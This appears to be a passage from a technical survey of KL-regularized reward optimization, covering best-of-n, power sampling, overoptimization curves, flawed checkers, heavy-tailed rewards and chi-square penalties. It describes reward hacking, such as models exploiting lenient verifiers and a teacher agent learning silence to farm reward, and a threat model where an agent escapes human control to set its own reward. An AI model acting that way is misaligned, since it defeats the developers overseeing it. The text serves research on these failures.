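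The method relies on a theorem that, for any bounded true utility, average true utility has at most one turning point as $n$ rises. This does not hold in general. Suppose responses between the 40th and 80th percentiles of proxy reward, or between the 98th and 99.9th, are good and all others are worthless. Best-of-n returns a good response 52% of the time for $n=2$, 28% for $n=10$, 77% for $n=100$ and 37% for $n=1{,}000$. A search that stopped at the first decline would settle on $n=2$. The theorem's conclusion holds for best-of-n if true utility rises with proxy reward up to some percentile and falls beyond it, which is the usual concern about flawed rewards.

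Khalaf and colleagues also study two softer versions of best-of-n. Soft best-of-n is the importance sampler described earlier, with a batch of $n$ responses. Best-of-Poisson picks the number of draws at random. When the utility is the percentile itself, Best-of-Poisson's divergence is within 0.007 nats of the Boltzmann policy's at the same expected utility. In one test, they made the proxy reward wrong for only the top 5% of 60,000 responses to a prompt. With about 50 or more draws, soft best-of-n with a tuned $\alpha$ achieved about 10% more true utility than ordinary best-of-n.

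Huang and colleagues prefer a pessimistic method, which discounts high rewards for responses that are rare under the prior. It replaces the KL penalty with one based on the chi-square divergence, which penalizes large density ratios more heavily. The best policy is then

$$P(x)=Q(x)\,\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{U(x)-c}{\beta}\right),$$

where the constant $c$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The density ratio now rises in a straight line with reward instead of exponentially. At $\beta=0.1$ the three-response model gives the decent response 81% of the time, the excellent one 19%, and the poor one never. The Boltzmann policy at the same $\beta$ gives the excellent response almost every time.

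The pessimistic method estimates $c$ from a batch of draws and then uses rejection sampling. More draws bring the sampled policy closer to the target policy, but they don't make it optimize the proxy more strongly, because $\beta$ alone determines the target. In best-of-n, $n$ sets both the amount of computation and how strongly the policy optimizes the proxy. In the worst case, the shortfall in true utility shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon$ with the pessimistic method and to $\varepsilon^{2/3}$ with best-of-n. For $\varepsilon=0.01$, these terms are 0.01 and about 0.046, ignoring other factors.

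In the experiments, the pessimistic method clearly helped when the reward model was weak. On grade-school mathematics with the Phi-3-Mini model and the smallest reward model, best-of-8,192 lowered accuracy by 5.6% compared with a single draw, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%. With the largest reward model, best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1% and the pessimistic method by 12.4%. Many of the differences across tasks were not statistically significant. The comparison also favoured the pessimistic method, since the researchers tuned its $\beta$ but fixed the number of draws for best-of-n.

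### Power sampling

Karan and Du apply whole-response sharpening to a base model, one that has had no reinforcement learning. They sample from the distribution proportional to $Q(x)^k$, where $k$ is the power (they call it $\alpha$). We can rewrite this as

$$Q(x)^k=Q(x)\,e^{(k-1)\ln Q(x)}.$$

Power sampling therefore produces a Boltzmann policy with an inverse temperature of $k-1$, whose utility is the base model's log probability for the response. It uses no reward from people or a checker. With $k=4$, the model with three responses would give the poor response 99.99% of the time. The method improves answers only where the base model already assigns higher probability to good responses than to bad ones.

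Karan and Du avoid summing over all responses by using the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which needs only ratios of probabilities. The model generates a block of 192 tokens. The algorithm then picks a random position in the text so far, has the model regenerate everything after it, and accepts or rejects the new version based on each version's probability under the target and the model's probability of proposing it. After ten such attempts, the model generates the next block.

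They tested this with $k=4$ on mathematics (MATH500), programming (HumanEval) and science questions (GPQA). They compared it with ordinary token-by-token sampling at $T=1/4$ and with models trained with GRPO on mathematics problems.

| Model and test | Base model | Low sampling temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
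| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA | 27.8% | 35.3% | 38.9% | 39.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |

Power sampling gained 25.2 percentage points over the base model on MATH500, but ordinary low-temperature sampling gained 19.4. Power sampling's 59.8-point lead over GRPO with Phi-3.5-mini is partly due to a weak baseline, since GRPO training made that model worse at programming. Still, power sampling beat low-temperature sampling in every row of the results table, which supports the argument for sharpening whole responses.

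Power sampling gave longer answers than the base model on MATH500, even though it favours high-probability responses and every extra token lowers a response's probability. Its answers averaged 679 tokens, compared with 600 for the base model and 671 for the GRPO model. Power sampling also kept more variety than GRPO. When a problem counted as solved if any of several attempts was correct, it did better than the GRPO model, and with many attempts it matched the base model.

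Accuracy was highest at $k=4$ and changed little for other values above 2. The main drawback is that the method uses about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) builds on the method by using entropy to guide the sampling.

Applying the same operation to a tuned model would lower the sampling temperature over whole responses instead of individual tokens. It would multiply $\alpha$ by $k$ and also raise the prior to the power $k$.

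| Method | What it scales | Cost | What it leaves fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling temperature $T$ | The log probability of each next token, by $1/T$ | None | The order of the options for each next token |
| Mixing with weight $\lambda$ | The implicit reward, and so $\alpha$, by $\lambda$ (approximately, when done by token) | Twice the time and memory | The prior |
| Best-of-n | The log of the reward percentile, by $n-1$ | $n$ responses and their scores | The prior; the result is also the same for any reward scale |
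| Power sampling with power $k$ | The log probability of each whole response, by $k$ | About 9 times the tokens in Karan and Du's tests | The order of whole responses by probability |

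## Raising the inverse temperature when the reward is flawed

As the inverse temperature rises, the expected proxy reward never falls, but true utility can. A close relative of the variance law gives the condition. Under the Boltzmann policy, the average true utility is $\sum_x Q(x)V(x)e^{\alpha U(x)}/Z$. Differentiating it with the quotient rule gives

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\mathrm{E}[V]=\mathrm{E}[UV]-\mathrm{E}[U]\,\mathrm{E}[V]=\mathrm{Cov}[U,V].$$

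As $\alpha$ rises, average true utility therefore changes at a rate equal to the covariance between true utility and the proxy reward over the policy's current responses. Raising $\alpha$ helps as long as higher-scoring responses tend to be better, and hurts once they tend to be worse. With a perfect reward, the covariance is the reward's variance, which can't be negative, so true utility never falls.

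Suppose the poor, decent and excellent responses keep their rewards of 0, 1 and 2, but the "excellent" one is actually harmful, perhaps because it supports a persuasive answer with invented sources. The true utilities are then 0, 1 and $-1$.

| $\alpha$ | Proxy reward | True utility | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.061 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.140 | 0.034 |
| 1.2 | 0.40 | 0.144 | 0.003 |
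| 2 | 0.83 | 0.06 | −0.249 |
| 3 | 1.46 | −0.33 | −0.445 |
| 10 | 2.00 | −1.00 | −0.001 |

True utility peaks at $\alpha=1.21$, when the policy is only 0.21 nats from the prior. It drops below its starting value at $\alpha=1.90$. By $\alpha=10$ the covariance is close to zero again, but only because the policy almost always gives the harmful response.

A test of the reward on ordinary outputs would look reassuring, because reward and utility have a correlation of 0.58 under the prior, but at $\alpha=3$ it is $-0.71$. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, base a definition of reward hacking on this pattern. They call a reward a proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the behaviour of some base policy, and say hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy gives less true reward than the base policy had. They found reward hacking in simulations of traffic, a pandemic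 and blood-glucose control, and also in RLHF. In the traffic simulation, average speed is a sensible proxy for short commutes as long as cars drive roughly as people do.

Developers could apply the covariance law by sampling responses from the current policy, having people rate them, and computing the covariance between the ratings and the rewards. A negative covariance would mean that lowering $\beta$ further would do harm. A positive covariance would be weaker evidence that lowering it would help, since a response too rare to appear in the sample can dominate at a slightly higher $\alpha$.

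Random error alone doesn't make true utility fall. Let $U=V+X$, where the error $X$ is independent of $V$ under the prior. Because $e^{\alpha U}=e^{\alpha V}e^{\alpha X}$, $V$ and $X$ stay independent under every Boltzmann policy, and the covariance of $U$ and $V$ is the variance of $V$. True utility then rises with $\alpha$ exactly as it would under a perfect reward, but some of the policy's divergence from the prior goes into raising $X$ instead of $V$. If $V$ and $X$ are both normal with a standard deviation of 1, a policy 8 nats from the prior gains 2.8 units of true utility, compared with 4 under a perfect reward.

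### Overoptimization curves

The classic measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Measuring true utility with human labels would have been too expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project instead. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers trained proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels. They then optimized GPT-3 policies against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

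The gold score first rose and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, these curves fitted the results:

$$\text{best-of-}n:\ \ d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad\qquad \text{RL}:\ \ d\,(a-b\ln d).$$

The coefficients $a$ and $b$ depend on the proxy and the method. The curve peaks where its slope is zero, at $d=a/2b$ for best-of-n and at $d=e^{a/b-1}$ for RL. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to about 6 nats, and it correctly predicted the results up to 10 nats. The RL formula can't hold near the origin, where its slope is infinite.

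The covariance law explains why a curve might start out linear in $d$. At small $\alpha$, the gain in true utility, like the gain in proxy reward, is proportional to $d$, and is about $\sqrt2\,r\,\sigma_V\,d$, where $r$ is the correlation between the two under the prior and $\sigma_V$ is the standard deviation of true utility. On this account, $a$ reflects how well the proxy works on ordinary responses, and $b$ reflects how the relationship changes as the policy moves. Gao and colleagues similarly attribute the shortfall in $a$ mainly to noise, and most of $b$ to responses unlike those on which the proxy was accurate. But most of their RL runs had no KL penalty, so the policies needn't have been Boltzmann policies.

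Proxies that were larger or trained on more data gave higher peaks, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion because it started from a higher score, but both peaked at almost the same divergence.

RL used much more KL than best-of-n to reach the same proxy reward, so a divergence that is safe for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for another.

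### A penalty compared with stopping early

Gao and colleagues also ran RL with several KL coefficients. At a given divergence, a KL penalty raised the proxy reward but did not measurably improve the gold score. Penalized runs stopped improving earlier, at a point on the curve of gold score against KL that an unpenalized run also passed through. The penalty therefore affected true utility much like early stopping.

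The theory predicts the first half of this result, because a Boltzmann policy has the most proxy reward of any policy with the same divergence. It does not imply that true utility will also increase, and in these runs all of the additional proxy reward was error.

This is evidence that the penalty doesn't selectively remove bad optimization and leave good optimization in place. But it comes from one environment, and the researchers warn that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. PPO also limits how far each update moves the policy from its recent versions. The researchers observed that this indirect restraint seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty, and they couldn't explain why.

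### How much divergence the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They assume that the true utilities of responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. For a policy with a KL budget of $K$ nats and $M$ comparisons to learn from, they prove that

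$$\text{gain in true utility}\ \le\ \sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the fraction of all responses that are candidate answers to a given prompt.

The KL divergence from the prior and the amount of data limit the policy's gain for different reasons. With normally distributed utilities, no policy within $K$ nats of the prior can gain more than $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, even with a perfect reward. The data limit the gain because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses and provide no information about the rest. On average, about $2pM$ of the compared responses suit the prompt, and the policy can do no better than pick the best of them. The best of many normal draws improves very slowly as the number of draws grows. If $p=1$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit only from $3.8\sigma$ to $5.2\sigma$.

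Divergence beyond roughly $\ln(pM)$ nats therefore can't raise the ceiling. For 300,000 comparisons, this threshold is 12.6 nats if $p=1$ and 5.7 nats if $p=0.001$. The bound doesn't imply that true utility falls past this point; whether it does depends on the covariance.

The experiments updated Gao and colleagues' design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. For each of 128 new prompts, the researchers drew 8,192 responses and applied either best-of-n or Boltzmann weights. The peak gold score grew roughly with $\sqrt{\ln M}$, and this form explained 95–99% of the variation. Growth proportional to $M$ or $\sqrt M$ fitted far worse. The evidence for $\sqrt{\ln M}$ over $\ln M$ is weaker, because the two fitted about equally well with the smallest proxy and $\ln M$ fitted slightly better with noisy labels. Aouad and colleagues reweighted samples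 from a fixed model, so their results support the law for idealized policies but don't yet show that RL training follows it.

### Flawed checkers

One might hope that RLVR avoids the problem because a program checks the answers. If the reward is pass or fail, the Boltzmann policy changes only how often responses pass. The average utility of passing responses to a prompt stays the same at every $\alpha$, and so does that of failing ones. The covariance is

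$$\Pr(\text{pass})\,\Pr(\text{fail})\,\big(\mathrm{E}[V\,|\,\text{pass}]-\mathrm{E}[V\,|\,\text{fail}]\big),$$

and its sign never changes. For a single prompt, true utility therefore can't rise and then fall.

True utility averaged over prompts can rise and then fall as $\alpha$ increases. Suppose that at $\alpha=0$ the policy finds real solutions to half the prompts in half of its attempts. The other prompts are so hard that only exploits pass, once in a thousand attempts. Let a solution be worth 1, an exploit $-1$ and a failure 0. The average true utility is 0.25 at $\alpha=0$, 0.47 at $\alpha=3$ and 0.02 at $\alpha=10$. The easy prompts improve first, and exploits on the hard ones later more than cancel the gain.

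Random mistakes by the checker do much less harm. If it reverses its verdict with probability $\epsilon$, the average rewards of right and wrong answers differ by $1-2\epsilon$ instead of 1. This has the same effect on the ideal policy as lowering the inverse temperature from $\alpha$ to $(1-2\epsilon)\alpha$. For example, reversing 10% of verdicts at $\alpha=3$ has the same effect as lowering $\alpha$ to 2.4.

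*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) tested this with a model of about 1 billion parameters and grade-school mathematics problems. Reversing 10% of verdicts did not measurably reduce validation accuracy, which was 51.6% compared with 51.7% for exact rewards. Rewarding only the format of the answer was much worse. The model used the right format 97% of the time, but its test accuracy was 26.0% in one run and 22.5% in the other. Test accuracy was 44.4% with exact rewards and 18.3% with three-example prompting and no RL. The format reward was nearly at its maximum, so further training on it would have achieved little.

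If developers know how often a checker errs in each direction, they can correct for it. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) describes training with a checker that passed 10% of wrong answers and failed 20% of right ones. One correction subtracts 0.1 from each reward and divides the result by 0.7, which restores the original average difference between right and wrong answers. It improved on uncorrected training and came close to training with clean rewards. For an ideal Boltzmann policy, this correction is equivalent to raising $\beta$ by about 43%. The equivalence holds only because the errors were random.

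Errors that the model can learn to exploit are more serious. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), the model trained on scores from a degraded checker while an exact checker also scored every response. One lenient checker gave a final score of 0.940 on held-out questions, while the true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. The model learned to add citations, which this checker didn't penalize, and its answers became slightly shorter, so monitoring length wouldn't have revealed the problem. Another lenient checker had a similar effect, with a final score of 0.974 against a true score of 0.692. One of the four types of fault tested was harmless.

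Training can also produce more exploits relative to real solutions than the Boltzmann formula implies. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) derives conditions under which actual policy updates favour exploits over correct answers with the same reward. The limit that a pass/fail reward places on the ideal policy may therefore not hold for the trained one.

### Heavy-tailed error

The argument that independent error is harmless assumes that a Boltzmann policy exists. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies heavy-tailed rewards, for which none exists. A reward $U$ is heavy-tailed if $Q(U>t)$ falls more slowly than any exponential, meaning that $e^{ct}\,Q(U>t)$ grows without limit as $t$ grows, for every positive $c$. Financial returns are a standard example, while a normal distribution is light-tailed.

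For a heavy-tailed reward, the partition function $Z$ is infinite at every positive $\alpha$, because responses with rewards above $t$ contribute at least $e^{\alpha t}\,Q(U>t)$ to it, and this grows without limit as $t$ increases. So no Boltzmann policy exists, however large $\beta$ is, and for any policy with finite free energy there is another with higher free energy.

Kwa and colleagues show how little divergence such policies need. Suppose that rewards above $t$ have a prior probability of $1/t^3$. Consider a policy that follows the prior except that, once in 100,000 times, it gives a response with a reward above a million. This raises the average reward by at least 10, with a divergence of about 0.0003 nats. With a threshold of a billion and a frequency of one in 100 million, the average reward still rises by at least 10, but the divergence is less than a millionth of a nat. If the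 frequency falls slightly more slowly than the threshold rises, the average reward grows without limit while the divergence goes to zero.

If the reward's heavy tail comes from errors and true utility is light-tailed, true utility does not improve. The policy is almost always identical to the prior, and its average true utility approaches the prior's as the KL divergence vanishes. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

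They prove the opposite for error that is light-tailed and independent. If true utility has no upper limit, it grows without limit as $\beta$ goes to zero. The covariance law gives much the same result, since with independent error true utility rises as it would under a perfect reward. The theorem needs slightly thinner tails than its wording suggests. An exponential tail counts as light, but if the tail declines like $e^{-t}$, $Z$ is infinite for all $\alpha \ge 1$ and the optimal policy ceases to exist before $\beta$ reaches zero.

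Similar results hold without a KL penalty. Kwa and colleagues consider what amounts to a satisficer with a rising threshold. Under somewhat stronger conditions, its true utility returns to the prior's average if the error is heavy-tailed, and grows without limit if the error is sufficiently light-tailed. When the sum of two heavy-tailed quantities is very high, it usually comes from one extreme value rather than two fairly large ones. So if the error has the heavier tail, a very high reward almost always comes from a very large error.

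### Tests on real reward models

A language model with a length limit has finitely many responses, so its rewards are bounded and can't be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. They can still have the same effect in practice if they reach large enough values. A response with a prior probability of $e^{-1000}$ and a reward lead of a million points would dominate the policy at a $\beta$ of about 1,000. With a lead of 10 points, it would do so only near $\beta=0.01$.

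Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model. The rewards were approximately normal except for Starling's scores on random tokens, whose distribution was ambiguous but consistent with a light tail.

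Sampling can't reach the extremes, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The highest-scoring sequence had a reward of 2.24 and a log probability of about $-1{,}340$ under the chat model. They report the chat model's average reward as 0.33. They then consider a policy that outputs this sequence 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like the chat model. Its divergence from the chat model is $0.01\times(1339.7-4.6)=13.35$ nats, and its gain in reward should be $0.01\times(2.2377-0.3329)=0.019$. The paper gives 0.0257, which would be right if the average reward were $-0.3329$, so the reported average is probably missing a minus sign.

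The gain is tiny in either case. If rewards are normally distributed, a Boltzmann policy with the same KL divergence gains 5.2 standard deviations. At $\beta=0.1$, the sequence would have to exceed the average reward by about 134 points to offset its penalty, but it does so by at most 2.6.

These tests make catastrophic Goodhart unlikely for the two models, but the search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences, and a light-tailed reward suggests but doesn't prove that its error is light-tailed. The independence assumption probably fails too, since Gao and colleagues saw true utility fall with reward models that may well have had light tails. Kwa and colleagues suspect that responses with large errors also tend to have features that people dislike.

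Even an unbiased, light-tailed error can stop average utility from rising indefinitely if the error depends on utility. In one of the paper's examples, true utility is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward equals utility except for responses with utilities between $-1$ and 1, where it has a normal error with a variance of 4. The highest rewards then come mostly from these middling responses. As the reward threshold rises, the average utility of the responses that pass it approaches 1, whereas without the error it would grow without limit. The paper gives the limit as 0, but the better middling responses are more likely to pass the threshold.

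Kwa and colleagues deliberately produced the catastrophic case in training. Their proxy reward was a reward model's score, treated as the true utility, plus a heavy-tailed bonus based on how often the word "the" appeared. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on it using PPO and an adaptive penalty that targeted a KL divergence of 0.5 nats. The model wrote reasonable text at first, but later its responses were crowded with "the" and the proxy reward passed a billion. Clipping the rewards would have prevented this. The experiment shows that an adaptive KL penalty can fail in this way, but not that ordinary rewards cause the failure.

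### Bounded rewards

Clipping works because a small divergence can't raise the average of a bounded reward by much. By Pinsker's inequality, the average of a reward with a range of 1 can rise by at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. At 0.0003 nats this limit is 0.012 points, compared with a gain of at least 10 in the heavy-tailed example.

The bound has to apply to each response's reward. If developers instead cap a function of the average reward, a policy can reach the cap through rare responses with enormous reward errors while its divergence stays near zero. Near-optimal policies then have barely more true utility than the prior.

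Bounding the reward can also introduce an error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent, whose real gains and losses are heavy-tailed. If its designers clip the reward, the agent has no reason to avoid a ruinous loss more than a merely bad one. A bound also doesn't correct ordinary ranking mistakes. The harmful response in the table never scores more than 2, but it still comes to dominate the policy as the inverse temperature rises.

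### Penalizing large density ratios

Another remedy is to train with the chi-square penalty that the pessimistic alternative to best-of-n uses. The chi-square divergence is the policy's average density ratio minus one:

$$\chi^2(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x\frac{P(x)^2}{Q(x)}-1.$$

Raising a one-in-a-million response to a probability of 1% gives a KL divergence of 0.08 nats but a chi-square divergence of about 100.

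The chi-square divergence also limits how much a reward model's errors can grow. Tang and colleagues show that the gap between average reward and average true utility is at most $\sqrt{1+\chi^2}$ times the reward model's root-mean-square error on its training distribution. In the example with the harmful response, this error is 0.3 under the prior. At $\alpha=3$ the factor is 6.05, so the gap can be at most 1.82. The actual gap is 1.80, which is larger than any utility in the example.

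A penalty of $\frac{\beta}{2}\chi^2$ leads to a simple law. As long as every response keeps a positive probability, the best policy is $Q(x)\,(1+(U(x)-\mathrm{E}_Q[U])/\beta)$, and its true utility is

$$\mathrm{E}[V]=\mathrm{E}_Q[V]+\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{Cov}_Q[U,V].$$

This covariance is taken under the prior, so it doesn't change as $\beta$ falls. If the proxy tracks true utility on ordinary responses, weakening the penalty keeps raising true utility until some response reaches a probability of zero. In the example this happens at $\beta=0.11$, where true utility is 0.64, compared with at most 0.144 under a KL penalty at any $\beta$. The chi-square policy is then 2.3 nats from the prior, about eleven times as far as the KL-penalized policy where its true utility peaks, so staying close in KL didn't protect it. Below $\beta=0.11$ the protection fades, and at $\beta=0.01$ the model always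 gives the harmful response.

This fits Laidlaw and colleagues' theoretical result that a stronger correlation under the base policy allows weaker regularization. They apply the penalty to occupancy measures, which describe how often an agent visits each situation and takes each action there. A small change in actions can lead to very different situations, as when a slight turn of the wheel takes a car off the road, but a penalty on actions alone would barely increase. In their experiments, penalizing occupancy measures gave more true reward than penalizing actions in every environment. The chi-square version was less sensitive to its coefficient than the KL version and often did better.

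Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that overoptimization is partly a fault of the algorithm, so better use of the same data can reduce it. In existing analyses of KL-penalized methods, the amount of data needed depends on how well the data cover the worst-covered policy that training might reach. With a chi-square penalty, it depends only on how well they cover the policy one hopes to match. Their method changes one line of DPO, replacing the implicit reward $\beta\ln(P(x)/Q(x))$ with $\beta\left[P(x)/Q(x) + \ln(P(x)/Q(x))\right]$. A response 1,000 times as likely under $P$ as under $Q$ then has an implicit reward of about $1{,}007\beta$, compared with $6.9\beta$ in ordinary DPO.

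The chi-square penalty also rules out the catastrophic policies for many heavy-tailed rewards. If the reward has a finite standard deviation $\sigma_U$ under the prior, no policy can raise the expected reward above its prior mean by more than $\sigma_U\sqrt{\chi^2}$, so the gain goes to zero as the divergence does. This guarantee does not hold if the variance is infinite.

But the penalty also limits the probability of rare responses that deserve their high scores. If the excellent response really were excellent, the chi-square policy at $\beta=0.11$ would have a true utility of 1.18, while a Boltzmann policy at the same KL divergence would have 1.41. The chi-square penalty is the better choice when developers have more reason to distrust high scores on rare responses than to want those responses.

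### Robust objectives

Robust optimization changes the objective itself. The standard form scores a policy by its worst result under any reward function close to the learned one. Wang and colleagues find this too cautious and instead use regret, which is how far the policy's reward falls short of the best policy's under the same altered reward function. In their experiments, standard robust optimization reached a peak gold reward of only 0.79. PPO peaked at 1.20 and GRPO at 1.27, while the regret method did best, at 1.43.

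The exact solution spreads probability over the responses with the highest rewards. If the rewards for a prompt can change by at most 2 points in total, the model in the example gives the "excellent" response 75% of the time and the decent one 25%. That suits a reward whose ranking is roughly right, but here the ranking is wrong, and true utility is $-0.5$, worse than under the prior. The solution also ignores the prior. With unlimited uncertainty it makes all responses equally likely, so a language model would produce gibberish. In practice the method uses responses that the model samples, so it still depends on the starting model for sensible text.

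### Limiting the damage or correcting the target

Wang and colleagues object that keeping a policy near its reference can suppress useful improvement and hides the question of what the policy should optimize. The example supports them, since tuning $\beta$ raises true utility to 0.144 at most. Correcting the harmful response's score from 2 to $-1$ would raise it to 0.67 at $\alpha=3$, and towards 1 as $\alpha$ increased further. Developers also can't use a KL penalty to find where true utility peaks, because that depends on utilities they haven't measured.

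However, someone has to notice the fault before anyone can fix it. The harmful response makes up 1% of samples from the prior and 60% at $\alpha=3$, so some optimization helps to expose it. A penalty can keep the policy close enough to the prior that people catch such errors before they dominate. This favours alternating between a limited amount of RL and collecting new labels on the model's latest responses. Gao and colleagues estimate from their RL curve that splitting the same total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds, each with a new reward model, adds $b\,d\ln k$ to the final gold score. They didn't test this estimate, which assumes that the coefficients stay the same in every round and that the distances add up.

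New labels correct only the faults that labelers can recognize. If the invented sources in the "excellent" response look real to labelers, they will score it highly in every round. Gao and colleagues' curves leave out this kind of error, because their gold model was the true standard by definition.

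## How far the reference model restrains the trained policy

A KL penalty can keep a trained model close enough to its reference for people to catch the effects of a flawed reward, but this helps only if behaviour near the reference is acceptable. Ideally the reference would be the behaviour of trusted people, but developers instead have a network that predicts what people write. A policy can stay close to this network and still behave very differently from people.

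### Close to the imitator, far from the people

A policy can stay close to a reference model that closely imitates trusted people and still end up far from those people, because KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality. Suppose that the people take some harmful action once in a billion times, and that the imitator, which has too little data to rule the action out, takes it once in a thousand. The people's divergence from the imitator is only 0.001 nats, so by the usual measure the imitation is almost perfect. If reinforcement learning then raises the action's probability to 50%, the tuned policy's divergence is 2.8 nats from the imitator but 9.7 nats from the people. If the people never took the action, the tuned policy's divergence from them would be infinite.

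The direction of the divergence causes the problem. Pretraining minimizes $\mathrm{KL}(Q_{\text{people}}\,\|\,Q)$, which averages over what people do, so an imitator is penalized very little for giving some probability to things that people never do. The RLHF penalty averages over what the tuned policy does and compares it with the imitator, not with people. In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (2024), Cohen, Bengio and colleagues argue that a capable optimizer would exploit this gap, and that better imitation would hardly close it.

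### Why simple behaviour is cheap

The imitator is an idealized Bayesian predictor. It gives every program that might be generating people's actions a prior weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so a program ten bits longer starts with about a thousandth of the weight. It then reweights the programs by how well they predicted the data and acts on the weighted average of their predictions. This is Solomonoff induction, a formal version of Occam's razor that no computer can run exactly.

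Any program in the mixture can be modified to behave as before until some event $E$ happens, then search for a plan with expected utility above $v$ and follow it. If this modification takes 50 extra bits, the modified program starts with $2^{-50}$ of the original's weight, or about one part in $10^{15}$. The two programs make identical predictions until $E$ first happens, so no amount of data about people before then can change the ratio of their weights. The same is true for every other program in the mixture, so when $E$ first happens, at least one part in $2^{50}$ of the imitator's total weight predicts the optimizer's actions.

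So the imitator assigns any sequence of actions at least $2^{-50}$ times the probability the optimizer assigns it. The log ratio of the optimizer's probability to the imitator's can't exceed $50\ln 2$, or 34.7 nats, however long the sequence is.

The theorem replaces the 50 bits with description lengths. Let $\ell(\cdot)$ be the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies something, and let $h$ be the history so far. Then there is a constant $d$ such that, for every utility function $U$, every event $E$ that happens for the first time, and every $v$ below the best achievable value, some policy $P$ has an expected utility above $v$ and

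$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)\ <\ \big[\,d+\ell(U)+\ell(E)+\ell(v\,Q(h))\,\big]\ln 2.$$

The published version divides by $\log 2$ instead of multiplying, which in nats gives a looser bound than the proof. The constant covers the code for the search and a few conditional statements. The last term is the number the program needs to detect when its search has succeeded, and one can choose $v$ to make this number simple. The divergence covers everything the agent does from $E$ onwards, in the worst case over what it might observe.

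If the KL budget is larger than the bound, the best policy within it therefore achieves at least near-maximal utility. Whether this is dangerous depends on assumptions outside the theorem. Cohen and colleagues assume that $U$ is flawed enough for near-maximal utility to be unacceptable. In their main example, an agent can permanently get the highest reward only by escaping human control and setting its own reward, and it is clever enough to see this. If its task isn't urgent, it can imitate people without using any of its KL budget until something unprecedented happens, then use the whole budget.

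With a fixed coefficient instead of a budget, the size of the utility gain also matters. At 34.7 nats, the switch is worth making if it raises total utility by more than $34.7\beta$. When utility lies between 0 and 1, that is possible only if $\beta$ is below 0.029. But if rewards add up over time, an extra 0.01 per step for 100,000 steps comes to 1,000 points, which exceeds the 347-point penalty even at $\beta=10$.

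### Why more data barely helps

In the theorem, the amount of data matters only through $\ell(E)$, even though one would expect an imitator with more data to support a looser KL limit. The more the imitator has seen, the more complicated an event has to be to count as unprecedented.

Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that goes to infinity, even the logarithm of the logarithm of the logarithm of time. Their proof uses the arrival of a particular time step as the event. After a million steps, the billionth is still to come, and after a billion, the trillionth, but both take about the same number of words to describe. Cohen and colleagues see a practical parallel in self-driving cars, which keep encountering road conditions that their enormous datasets don't contain.

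A KL limit restrains the optimizer better than a limit on total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. With a total variation limit of 0.1, the optimizer can move a tenth of its probability to the highest-utility action, even if the base policy imitates people perfectly and no person would ever take that action. Under a KL limit, the optimizer must give zero probability to any action that has zero probability under the base policy. But a careful Bayesian imitator gives almost nothing zero probability, so this protection rarely applies.

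### A teacher that stopped talking

The experiment used Mixtral-8x7B, an open base model, both as the reference policy and as part of the environment. The agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, and the base model wrote the student's. After each student reply, a small sentiment classifier gave the agent a reward between 0 and 1 for how positive the reply was. An episode ended at 256 tokens.

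The researchers first tried an ordinary per-token penalty, but couldn't find a good coefficient. Either the agent found a rewarding strategy and the penalty became negligible, or the penalty was so strong that the agent never learned anything. They then built a policy that could not exceed a total KL budget for each episode, and gradually raised the budget to 10 or 20 nats. They ran three agents with the 20-nat budget and four with the 10-nat budget, but discarded one of the four because it had learned too little.

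The agents learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns a reward of 0.5. Empty turns use few tokens, so an agent can collect many of these rewards in one episode if both sides stay silent. With a KL limit of 20 nats, most of the agent's divergence from the base model came in the first few turns. After that, the base model also assigned a high probability to further silence, so continuing added little divergence. The agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more turns. With a limit of 10 nats, the agent used almost all of its allowed divergence on the spacing change and had moderate success.

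GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model and 10-nat agent | Base model, 84.7% | Base model, 71.0% |
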